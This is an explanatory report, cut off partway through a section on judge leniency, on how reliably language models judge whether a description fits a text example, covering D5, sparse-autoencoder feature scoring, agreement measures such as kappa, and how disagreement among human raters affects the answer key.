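# How reliable are language models at judging whether a description fits an example?

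## What does it mean for a language model to judge whether a description fits an example?

A language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers use such models as judges by giving them a short description and one example, usually a passage of text, and asking whether the description is true of the example. The model outputs yes or no, or sometimes a grade in between. A single verdict matters little, but some systems that search large datasets for patterns, or try to label the internal parts of a neural network, combine thousands of verdicts into a score. The judge's mistakes carry over into that score, which people use to decide which descriptions to believe.

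Take the description "mentions lack of legroom" and four sentences invented for the purpose:

- "Nine hours with no room for my legs." The description fits.
- "The museum closes at five on Sundays." It does not fit.
- "The seat was narrow and would not recline." It does not fit, although the complaint is of the same kind and could come from the same passenger.
- "I am six foot five and sat sideways all the way to Vancouver." People could argue either way.

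The judge receives a fixed question, roughly "does this text satisfy this property?", with the description and one of the sentences filled in, and returns an answer. The first two sentences are easy. The third tests whether the judge applies the description literally or also accepts sentences that only come close to it. The fourth has no settled answer, because most readers will infer a lack of legroom even though the passenger never mentions it.

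Sometimes a case is borderline because the description is ambiguous, even if it looks clear at first. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, give the example "mentions people", which may or may not fit "I woke up this morning" because that sentence mentions only one person. A better judge would not help here, so somebody has to rewrite the description, for instance as "mentions one or more humans".

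A description must also be something that can be true of a single example. "Is more likely to include slang" is a claim about a whole collection, so Zhong and colleagues had a language model rewrite such phrases (here, as "includes slang or colloquial terms") before judging began. Some unsuitable descriptions remained. When comparing American Airlines reviews with Delta reviews, their system proposed "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Read literally, that can only be true of reviews of American, no matter how rude Delta's staff are.

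### Describing how two collections of text differ

Suppose someone has thousands of reviews of one airline and thousands of another, and wants to know what passengers complain about more often in the first. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, divided this work between two models. The first, the proposer, is given a few texts from each collection and suggests descriptions that may hold more often in one than in the other. Their proposer, GPT-3, had room for only five texts from each collection, so its suggestions were guesses. The system repeated this step with different samples until it had 60 candidates. A second model, the judge (they call it a verifier), then tested each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and the system returned the five that did best.

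The system's results depend a good deal on that second model. The 2022 paper tested the system on 54 datasets that people had already described. A proposer without any special training produced something close to the human description for 4 of them when no judge sorted its suggestions, and for 17 when one did.

The judge in that system compared two texts, one from each collection, by answering a question such as whether sentence A is more positive than sentence B. It then answered the same question with the texts swapped. The score was 1 for a yes followed by a no, 0 for a no followed by a yes, and 0.5 for two identical answers. A judge that answered yes both times, perhaps because it favoured whichever text came first, therefore produced a score of 0.5, which favours neither text. The researchers used crowdworkers' majority vote on which text had more of the property as the reference answer.

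Comparing two texts suits a description like "is longer", which means little for a single text. But comparison doesn't show how often a description holds, because the model picks the first text whether it shows the property strongly or only slightly more than the second. The 2023 system, D5, switched to judging one example at a time, as the four sentences above illustrate.

D5 also provides definitions that are useful elsewhere. One is T(h, x), the certainty, from 0 to 1, that a description h is true of a text x. To estimate it, Zhong and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to choose among "Certainly Yes" (1), "Likely Yes" (0.75), "Neutral" (0.5), "Likely No" (0.25), "Certainly No" (0) and "Confusing/Cannot be decided", and averaged the answers. A "Confusing/Cannot be decided" answer counts as two scores of 0.5, so it moves the average closer to 0.5 than a "Neutral" answer does. If three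 people answer "Certainly Yes", "Likely Yes" and "Neutral" about the passenger who sat sideways, T is 0.75.

The validity of a description is then a difference of averages between collection A and collection B:

V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over A) − (average of T(h, x) over B)

Having crowdworkers check 21 of D5's 3,296 discoveries, on fewer than 200 texts each, cost about $1,500. So D5 replaces the crowdworkers with a judge, Flan-T5, an open model from Google that the researchers trained further on 3,138 human-rated pairs of description and text. The judge's verdicts are T′(h, x), and using T′ instead of T in the same subtraction gives the judged validity, V′(h).

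A made-up case with four reviews in each collection, and a judge that answers only yes or no, shows how the two can come apart:

| | Collection A | Average | Collection B | Average | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (T) | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.50 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.25 | V = 0.25 |
| Judge (T′) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | V′ = 0.50 |

The judge doubles the difference because it marked the third review in A as a yes, although people thought that review probably did not fit. If it had marked the review as a no, V′ would equal V.

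Gaps of this size do occur. When D5 compared reviews of Air Canada with reviews of its low-price subsidiary, "mentions lack of legroom" held more often for the subsidiary, with a V′ of 0.38 and a V of 0.16. The two figures come from different halves of the data, and V rests on a small sample, so chance may explain part of the 0.22 gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the published p-values imply standard errors of only roughly 0.05 for V and 0.03 for V′.

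### Describing what a feature responds to

The second use of these judges is in interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside a neural network. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations. Describing each number, or neuron, separately is difficult because most neurons respond to several unrelated things.

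A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small extra network that tries to split this activity into cleaner units. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out the basic form. Call the list of activations a. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns it into a much longer list f, and the second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original from f:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

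ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Training adjusts the numbers in the W's and b's to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity in f, so nearly all of f is zero for any given token. Each position in f is a feature, which is active on a token when its value is above zero.

This procedure does not show what a feature is about. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) worked with SAEs in which fewer than 60 features are active at a time. Each SAE has up to 262,000 features, too many for people to label by hand. The researchers adapted a method from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe single neurons in the older GPT-2.

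The procedure starts by recording where each feature is active in a large body of text, here 10 million tokens. A language model then receives 40 short passages in which one feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description of the feature. For a feature active on "will return", "go back", "were forced to retreat" and "regression", the model wrote a description about directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A judge then receives the description and new passages, and predicts where the feature is active. The prediction can take several forms.

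In detection, the judge reads whole, unmarked passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues put five shuffled passages into each prompt, and the judge returns a list such as 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. This saves money because one set of instructions covers five verdicts, but it also makes the distinction between single-example and comparative judging less clear. A middling passage may look good next to four bad ones, and the verdict on it could change if the other passages were different.

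Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marks are on tokens where the feature fired in positive items, and on other tokens in negative items. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, which examined a large public collection of such items, that the placement of the marks can itself reveal the correct answer.

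Simulation, the original method of Bills and colleagues, is the most demanding test. The model predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activity over all tokens together. Suppose the passage is "they went back home" and the true activity is 0, 0, 8, 0. A prediction of 0, 0, 5, 0 scores a perfect 1, because correlation ignores the overall scale. A prediction of 0, 5, 0, 0 puts the activity one word too early and scores −0.33. In detection, both predictions would become the same correct answer, "yes". Simulation is also the most expensive test. The version that predicts one token at a time costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

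The tests require different judgments, so the same description can score well on one and badly on another. In Paulo and colleagues' results, a description beginning "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection, where guessing gives 0.5. The judge could recognise such a verb once it was marked, but these verbs are so common in English that the description didn't help it choose between passages. Another description, of web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. A judge can easily tell a marked link from other marked text, but simulation requires it to predict which part of the link activates the feature, which is harder.

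The choice of negative passages also matters. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage is usually about something else and easy to reject. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds up to 50 harder negative passages per feature, on which a closely related feature is active but the tested feature is not. It also uses one model to write the descriptions and a different model to judge them, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark uses the same model for both.

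### Who decides the right answer

In both uses, the judge reads a description and an example and gives a verdict, but what makes the verdict right differs. In D5, the standard is how people understand the text, so a review mentions a lack of legroom if people who read it say it does. How well people agree with one another is a separate matter. In feature description, the standard is a measurement. *DLM-Scope* (2026), for instance, counts a passage as positive when the feature's activity on it passes a set threshold, regardless of whether the passage fits the description in the ordinary sense.

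*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) states the claim that such a test checks, which is that the neuron is active on all the texts the description picks out and on no others. This is a demanding standard for a one-sentence description. In a worked example from the detection prompt used by Paulo and colleagues, the description is of words for American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The answer key accepts a passage about a tackle and a guard but rejects one about a defensive end. The description fits neither passage if read strictly and both if read loosely. If the key records where some feature fired, it is correct, but no reader could have worked it out from the description.

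A mismatch between the judge's prediction and the feature's actual activity has three possible causes.

The description may be wrong. One of Paulo and colleagues' features fired on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". A description based only on the passages with the strongest activity covered buffers in the sense of things that separate or protect, and scored 0.74 in detection. A description based on the whole range of activity also mentioned the television show, and scored 0.93. A judge that correctly applied the narrower description would reject "Buffy" and be scored as wrong, because the feature does fire on it.

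Or the feature may have no simple description, at least in terms of the text that activates it. The same researchers found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It is active wherever such words are likely to come next, and those places are hard to describe in a sentence. Its detection score was 0.6.

The judge may also be poor at the task. Paulo and colleagues got lower scores when they used a smaller model as the judge. On the same descriptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B, though the two gave similar results in detection and fuzzing.

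A detection score of 0.6 is compatible with any of these, or with a mixture. Changing the judge while keeping the description and passages the same reveals something about the judge, but it doesn't distinguish a bad description from a feature that is hard to describe. Scores can also change when the judge stays the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used one judge throughout and varied the body of text, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions and the descriptions' phrasing. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE, which is usually what researchers want to compare.

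### Counting the errors

Suppose people have settled, for 100 reviews, whether "mentions lack of legroom" fits. (With graded ratings this takes a cut-off, say a T above 0.5.) The judge then gives its verdicts on the same reviews:

| | Fits | Does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Judge rejects | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of reviews that truly fit, here 20 of 100. Sensitivity is the share of fitting reviews that the judge accepts, 18 of 20, or 0.9. Specificity is the share of non-fitting reviews that it rejects, 64 of 80, or 0.8. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, 0.85. Youden's index is their sum minus one, 0.7, which rescales balanced accuracy so that a useless judge gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

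Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 82%, only two points higher than a judge would score by rejecting everything. That judge's balanced accuracy would be 0.5 and its Youden's index 0. Plain accuracy also changes with the base rate. If half the reviews fitted and the original judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its plain accuracy would rise to 85%, but its balanced accuracy would not change.

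*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of measure can change which judge is selected. It compares two judges on 1,000 labelled cases, of which 8.3% were violations of a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the rest; the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but the first has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). The paper recommends balanced accuracy for choosing a judge whose verdicts will be used to compare how common something is in different places, as in D5's V′. That advice is sound for such comparisons, though someone for whom a false acceptance is much worse than a miss would want the two rates separately. Comparative judging mostly avoids the problem because pairs produce balanced labels by construction, so plain accuracy is enough.

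Researchers can draw up the same table for a detection test, with columns labeled "active" and "inactive", and do the same arithmetic. But a balanced accuracy of 0.85 would then depend on the description and the feature as well as the judge. To measure the judge's own sensitivity and specificity, researchers would have to ask people whether the description fits the same passages.

How often a judge is right when it accepts a passage also depends on the base rate, meaning how common passages that activate the feature are. Paulo and colleagues test each feature on 100 passages where it is active and 100 where it is not. In such a test, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 would be right on about 82% of the passages it accepts. In ordinary text, where perhaps one passage in a thousand activates the feature, the same judge would be right on fewer than one in 200 of the passages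 it accepts.

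## How often do these judges agree with people, and what if people disagree?

Human labels cost money, so published comparisons between judges and people tend to be small. Some use a cheaper substitute, such as the class labels that came with a dataset or the verdicts of a larger model. Two judges with the same 90% agreement rate may therefore have been compared against very different things.

### The judges of 2022 and 2023

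In 2022 Zhong and colleagues tested their judge separately from the rest of their system. The judge was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, which they had trained further for the task. They used the same 54 datasets as in their test of the whole system. Each dataset divides texts into two classes, for instance by topic, stance or grammaticality. The judge received a human-written description of one class and pairs of texts, one from each class, and the researchers measured how often it picked the text from the described class. Guessing would be right half the time. Larger versions of the judge did better than smaller ones, and the extra training helped. But the average accuracy was still "much lower than 1", and the researchers concluded that a judge like this might not yet be good enough to replace people in evaluating descriptions.

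Some of the shortfall may have come from the answer key, which was the dataset's class labels. These can differ from what people would say about the description. Zhong and colleagues found such a mismatch in one well-known dataset. Several research groups had treated its two halves as subjective and objective sentences, but they are snippets from film reviews and sentences from plot summaries. In a test like this, a judge that found a plot-summary sentence more subjective than a review snippet would lose a point, even if every reader agreed with it.

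The judge's training examples were also unusually clean. GPT-3 wrote texts to fit a few hundred descriptions, three crowdworkers checked each text, and the researchers kept those that a majority accepted. They also banned certain words for each description, so that "I love school" could not serve as an example of "loves school" just by repeating its words. This is a sensible way to teach the meaning of a description, but it leaves out most of the borderline cases found in real text.

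D5's judge, a year later, was trained on messier material. Zhong and colleagues had three models (a version of GPT-3, Flan-T5 and a model trained on human feedback) label whether various descriptions fitted real texts. Crowdworkers then rated 3,138 pairs of description and text, chosen to balance each model's yeses and noes. This balance matters because a random text seldom fits a random description. It probably also brought in many texts that a model had wrongly accepted, which a judge most needs in its training. The researchers split their problems into three groups and judged each group with a version trained on the other two, so that the judge hadn't already seen the answers.

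The published check on D5's judge compared V′ and V for whole descriptions. Their rank correlation was 0.71 across the discoveries that passed a significance test, which Zhong and colleagues call "informative yet unreliable". This doesn't show how often the judge and people agree about a single text, because two averages can be close even when the verdicts behind them differ. The researchers had also picked descriptions that crowdworkers could judge without expert knowledge, so the figure doesn't cover harder ones.

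### Checks on newer models

Both of those judges are much weaker than current models. Newer comparisons make little use of human judgments. For example, Paulo and colleagues scored judges against feature activity, so their results provide little evidence of how often judges agree with human readers.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, wanted to know how cheap a model they could use to judge descriptions of SAE features. They had each model rate whether the described concept was absent from a passage, partly present or clearly present, and compared its ratings with GPT-4o's. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, had GPT-5-nano decide whether short texts for language learners contained a given construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in -ing. They checked its decisions against another model's and,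 on a small sample, against those of 11 people. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to sort research ideas into categories, a related task in which the model picks a label from a list instead of answering yes or no.

| Judge | Compared with | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 287,715 ratings of passages for SAE features | Same rating for 93.4% of the passages GPT-4o rated "absent", 44.8% of "partial" and 79.3% of "clear" |
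| GPT-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Texts from the grammar study's first experiment | Same verdict on 94.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11 crowdworkers | 72 texts from the same experiment | Model accepted 63 of 72 (88%); 81% of people's verdicts were yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Two of the study's authors | 150 research papers | Kappa (agreement beyond chance, explained below) of 0.84 and 0.81 for two category labels and 0.93 for a set of scores |

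The grammar study comes closest to a direct test of a current model on this task. McCurdy and colleagues published the human verdicts as averages for 12 groups of six texts. In every group, GPT-5-nano accepted at least as large a share as people did, and the largest gap was 18 points. In a second experiment with longer texts, the model accepted all nine texts that had a single target construction, while 83% of people's verdicts on them were yes. But the model was stricter than people on one group of texts that were supposed to contain six constructions each, finding 28% of the constructions while people found 43%.

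These averages don't measure how often the model and a person agreed about the same text. Each could accept five texts out of six but reject a different one. The people also saw only the name of the construction and two example sentences, whereas the model received the full entry from the English Grammar Profile, a reference work that lists grammar skills by level. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in instructions.

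The kappas for research ideas are high, but there are two reasons to expect lower ones elsewhere. The two authors checked labels that the model had already produced, and people may accept a label that they would not have chosen themselves. The researchers had also used the same 150 papers to calibrate their categories, so the model might do worse on other papers.

McCurdy and colleagues also ran GPT-5-nano on texts from two earlier studies that had used specialised software to detect grammar. In one set, written by GPT-4o, the older software found the target construction in 91.5% of cases and GPT-5-nano in 81.1%. In another set, written by a smaller model, trained classifiers had found 43.2% of the targets and GPT-5-nano found 53.8%. The general trends held with either judge, so the choice of judge mattered little for comparing systems. But estimates of how often the construction occurred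 differed by about ten percentage points depending on the judge.

### What agreement between two models shows

When two judges disagree on a question with a definite yes-or-no answer, exactly one of them is wrong. GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 5.5% of texts, so their average error rate must be at least half of that, or 2.75%. It could be much higher, because both models could be wrong on texts where they agree. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each would be right about 97% of the time. But if both had the same wrong idea of what a degree adverb is, they would agree on every text where that idea mattered, and their 94.5% agreement rate would not reveal the mistake. Shared mistakes are plausible because language models learn from similar text.

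McCurdy and colleagues published six of the disagreements with the correct answers, and GPT-5-nano was right in four. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted a text containing "relax and enjoy the sun" as an example of "enjoy" followed by an -ing verb. GPT-5-nano wrongly accepted a text that only mentioned the words "enjoying" and "ing". Most of the disagreements in the full set were about texts written by the smallest models, often with borderline grammar, so the agreement rate also depends on how well written the texts are.

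Puri and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their reference because it did better on general benchmarks. Their results therefore show how closely a cheaper model agrees with GPT-4o, which is useful for someone choosing between the two, but they do not measure GPT-4o's own errors.

Their data also show how raw agreement can mislead. GPT-4o rated the concept absent in 243,233 of the 287,715 passages, so a program that always answered "absent" would agree with it 84.5% of the time. If the published rates hold for all the passages, GPT-4o mini agrees with GPT-4o about 88% of the time, and a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B does so about 84% of the time, slightly less often than the program. Yet the Llama model recognised 92.6% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as clear cases, far more than GPT-4o mini did, and the program would recognise none.

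Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of yeses but handed them out at random, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. Suppose a description fits few reviews, and a judge and a person each accept 20 out of 1,000:

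| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Judge rejects | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judge and the person agree on 970 reviews, so pₒ is 0.97. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.9608. Kappa is then 0.0092 / 0.0392, or about 0.23. Kappa is the better measure here, because the judge accepted only five of the 20 reviews that the person accepted.

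Kappa changes with the base rate, even when agreement stays the same. GPT-5-nano accepted 63 of the 72 grammar texts that people also rated. If both models accepted that share of texts in general, their 94.5% agreement would give a kappa of 0.75. If they accepted half, the same agreement would give 0.89. This makes kappas from different datasets hard to compare, so it helps to publish the full table of verdicts alongside kappa.

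### Which descriptions are hard to judge

The studies used different judges, reference labels and measures, so their figures can't be used to rank topic, style, grammar and so on by difficulty. Individual failures give some idea of where the difficulties lie.

Language models can struggle to check some surface properties of a text that a simple program handles easily. When Zhong and colleagues applied their 2022 system to a collection of spam, it correctly proposed that the spam had more hyperlinks, but its judge was less reliable than a simple rule at telling whether a message contained a link. The researchers suggested adding a separate component for numerical work, which would help with counting. Current models are presumably much better at finding links than that older judge. Still, a rule gives exact answers for links, word counts and sentence length with very little computation, so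 there is little reason to use a language model for them.

Grammatical descriptions often depend on how words relate to one another, although they look mechanical. One description in the grammar study required a degree adverb, such as "very", modifying an adjective. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a text about learning to "speak English very well and clearly", even though "very" modifies the adverb "well" there. Other entries in the English Grammar Profile require interpretation. One describes using "but" to add an unexpected contrast, and McCurdy and colleagues point out that raters may disagree about what is unexpected.

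In D5, V′ exceeded V by a far larger proportion for a description of style (informal tone and slang) than for one of topic ("mentions children or family"). This makes sense, since informality comes in degrees, while a text usually either mentions a child or doesn't. But these are only two descriptions, from different collections of text, so the difference could easily be a coincidence.

When a description takes expert knowledge to apply, people may be less reliable than the judge. Zhong and colleagues give the example "mentions psychedelics, such as LSD and shrooms", and say that it takes medical training to judge reliably whether someone's account of taking drugs fits it. A crowdworker who doesn't recognise the name of an obscure psychedelic may answer no, and a judge that correctly answers yes would then count as wrong.

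Another of their experiments shows how widely crowdworkers and specialists can disagree. Crowdworkers, the researchers and GPT-4 rated how relevant a proposed description was to what the user wanted to find out, rather than whether it fit a text. Crowdworkers' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the researchers' ratings, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4's. The researchers are not neutral, and three of them agreed only moderately with one another on the same question (a kappa of 0.56). Still, crowdworkers' answers were a poor substitute for the researchers' own, and a model that learned to imitate the crowdworkers would have agreed less with the researchers.

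Some crowdworkers' labels may also come from a model rather than a person, because a rater can paste each item into a chatbot and submit its answer. McCurdy and colleagues told their raters not to use AI assistants and excluded anyone who failed more than one of four attention checks, but these checks may miss a rater whose chatbot answers them correctly.

### When people give different answers

So far, this report has counted a judge's answer as an error when it differs from the human label. This works if people agree. But suppose two out of three people say that the passenger who sat sideways all the way to Vancouver "mentions lack of legroom". A majority vote makes the label "yes", so a judge's answer of "no" counts as an error, even though one of the three people gave the same answer.

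The 2022 system defined the right answer as the majority vote of its crowdworkers. This is practical, but it makes the right answer depend on who votes. Zhong and colleagues mention research in which people from different social backgrounds disagreed about whether a sentence was offensive. The same judge could therefore have a different accuracy when measured against a different group of raters.

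The majority vote of a small panel depends partly on which raters happen to be chosen. Suppose 60% of all potential raters would say yes to some text. The majority of a panel of three drawn at random would say yes about 65% of the time and no about 35%. Even a judge that always matched the majority of all potential raters would be marked wrong on about a third of such texts.

D5's six-option scale preserves more of the disagreement because it averages the ratings instead of taking a vote, but the average doesn't show why people were unsure. A T of 0.5 can come from three people who all choose "Neutral". It can also come from one "Certainly Yes", one "Neutral" and one "Certainly No", which suggests that people read the description or the text differently. Or all three may choose "Confusing/Cannot be decided", as the instructions recommend for the description "is better than group B", which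 makes no sense for a single text. In that last case, the description needs rewriting and the judge's answer is irrelevant. A judge that can only answer yes or no will be 0.5 away from the human label in all three cases, whichever answer it gives. This gap shouldn't be counted as an ordinary error, because the judge had no third option.

Researchers can reduce disagreement by choosing and instructing their raters. D5's raters had to pass an eight-question test with no more than one mistake. Their instructions included worked examples, one of which cautioned against accepting text that is merely related to the description. No example had "Neutral" as its answer, because the researchers wanted to discourage that choice. The test and instructions probably made the labels more consistent. But the test also selected people who already read descriptions roughly as the researchers did, so these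 raters may agree with each other more than readers in general would.

Puri and colleagues leave out borderline passages when they score a feature. GPT-4o rated 24,766 passages as partly expressing the concept and 19,716 as clearly expressing it, so more than half of the passages in which it found any trace of the concept were borderline. Leaving them out gives a cleaner comparison between clear positives and clear negatives, but readers can't tell from the score whether a description separates passages clearly or mostly produces borderline cases.

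Some systems write descriptions in a way that makes such cases likely. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) summarises how one of them, HypotheSAEs by Movva and colleagues, looks for patterns in text that predict an outcome. The system selects the SAE features that best predict the outcome. A language model then sees texts that activate a feature strongly and texts that do not activate it at all, and describes the difference. The model does not see texts that activate the feature weakly, so its description may leave it unclear whether they fit.

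Raters also change their minds as they work. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied people setting up automatic checks on language model outputs and described what they call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete set of rules beforehand.

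The same thing could easily happen with airline reviews. A rater might at first count only explicit complaints about legroom, but after reading several reviews that mention knees pressing against the seat in front, decide to count those too. The early labels would then follow a stricter rule than the later ones, and a judge given only the original four-word description could not match both. Relabeling the early reviews would make the labels consistent, but the judge still won't have the new rule unless someone adds it to the description. Some apparent judge errors may therefore come from the rater changing the rule without writing it down.

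### Modelling raters' mistakes

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and statistics can help correct for it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) evaluated descriptions of neurons in image-recognition networks by having raters select the images that contained a described concept. To measure how often raters make mistakes, the researchers chose clear concepts that the dataset already had labels for, such as "lizard", and had nine people label each of 300 images. Individual raters were wrong about 13% of the time.

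The researchers then compared ways of combining several people's answers. One can average them or take a majority vote. Or one can use Bayes' rule, which also takes into account how common the concept is. Let π be the probability that the description fits before anyone has looked, η the error rate of a single rater, m the number of raters and y the number who say yes. Then the probability that the description fits is

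P = π(1 − η)ʸηᵐ⁻ʸ / [π(1 − η)ʸηᵐ⁻ʸ + (1 − π)ηʸ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ʸ]

Suppose a concept is present in 1% of images and raters are wrong 13% of the time. If one rater says yes, the probability that the concept is present rises from 1% to about 6%. If two raters both say yes, it rises to 31%, and if three all say yes, to 75%. A majority vote would treat all of these as a definite yes, which gives the yeses too much weight because mistaken yeses can outnumber correct ones when a concept is rare.

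Testing against majority votes can therefore make even a perfect judge look poor when few examples truly fit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples truly fit, and three raters are each independently wrong 13% of the time. Their majority is wrong on 4.6% of examples, so on average it accepts about 9.5 of the true cases and 46 false ones. A perfect judge would accept only the 10 true cases, so its sensitivity measured against the majority vote would be 17%.

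Real raters probably do better than this, because the calculation assumes they are equally likely to go wrong on every example. Mistakes tend to cluster on confusing examples, and hardly anyone sees a lizard in a photograph of a bus. This reduces the number of false yeses, but it also means that several raters may make the same mistake, which the formula doesn't allow for. Either way, when a description rarely fits, it makes sense to check the human yeses before counting the judge's disagreement as an error.

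The most efficient version of the method replaces the fixed 1% with an estimate for each image from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The CVPR 2026 version of *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, reports that their way of combining ratings cuts the number needed per image by a factor of about three. Together with a better choice of which images to show, it cuts the total cost by a factor of about 40.

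This is a good way to compare descriptions on a budget, but a questionable way to produce labels for testing a judge, because the labels would partly reflect a model's estimates. The 2025 results show some sign of this. For one of the two networks, the researchers ranked five methods of writing descriptions. Describe-and-Dissect came fourth when SigLIP did all the judging, second when the labels came from people with the fixed 1% starting point, and third when the researchers combined people's answers with SigLIP's estimates. A shift towards SigLIP's ranking is what one would expect, but the differences between neighbouring methods were small, so chance may have played a part.

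The formula also assumes that every question has a true answer that raters sometimes miss. That is reasonable for questions about lizards. If people disagree about whether a contrast is unexpected, more ratings will give a better estimate of how many people take each view, but they won't show which view is correct. More ratings also don't supply knowledge that the raters lack. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions over ones that need expertise.

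### Can a model take the place of a rater?

When people disagree with one another, no judge can agree with all of them, so a score of 80% may be as good as any person would get. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore compares the model with individual people. It sets one person aside and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people at least as well as that person does, with an allowance for the model being cheaper. It repeats this for each of the others, with a statistical correction for the multiple comparisons. If the model passes this comparison for at least half of the people, it counts as an acceptable replacement.

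This requires the same people to label every example, which projects that rely on crowd workers, as D5 did, often cannot arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that works without a record of who gave which label. This version draws a random sample of the examples, takes three human labels for each, and measures how well the labels agree using Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and measures the agreement again. It repeats this procedure many times with new random samples.

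A small loss of agreement is acceptable. With three labels per example, the default allowance is a tenth of the disagreement among people. If people have an alpha of 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4 and the allowance is 0.04, so agreement may fall to 0.56. The model passes if the loss stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the random samples. The allowance is smaller when people agree more, so a model has less room for error on a clear description than on a vague one. About 100 examples are often enough to run the test.

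Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best of five kinds of prompt for each combination, they passed in 95, or 47%, but this figure is somewhat inflated because each model had five chances to pass. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. The datasets cover many kinds of labelling, so these percentages are not estimates for judging whether a description fits an example. They are still a good reason to run the test on one's own descriptions before relying on a model.

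Passing the test means only that the model preserves the agreement among people about as well as a typical rater does. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test where human agreement is below 0.2, because there is too little agreement to preserve. The test cannot detect mistakes that people and the model share. For example, if the raters and the model all count any complaint about an aeroplane seat as a complaint about lack of legroom, the model will pass easily. A model can also pass while agreeing poorly with a minority of raters, because the test draws its human labels from the whole pool of raters. Where that matters, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group of people.

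## Do judges accept text that is only related to the description?

Suppose an airline review reads "Really love the flight!!" and the description is "mentions a good breakfast". The description doesn't fit, because the review doesn't mention food. But passengers who like a flight are probably more likely to have enjoyed the breakfast, and a rater in a hurry may accept the description because the review is positive. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Zhong and colleagues used this review to warn D5's crowdworkers about it. Since people make this mistake too, the human labels that researchers use to check a judge can contain it.

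A lenient judge has low specificity on hard negatives, meaning it often accepts examples that are close to the description in topic or wording but do not fit it. For "mentions lack of legroom", the review about a narrow seat that would not recline is a hard negative, and the sentence about the museum's closing time is an easy negative.

### Leniency and a general tendency to say yes

A judge can also accept bad examples because it says yes too often, whatever the text is about. Two invented judges show the difference:

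| Share of reviews accepted | Yes-prone judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions lack of legroom | 95% | 95% |
| Complains about something else to do with the seat | 30% | 40% |
| Is about something unrelated | 30% | 2% |

The lenient judge would score almost perfectly on a test that contained only legroom complaints and unrelated reviews, while the yes-prone judge would score badly on any test that included examples that don't fit the description.

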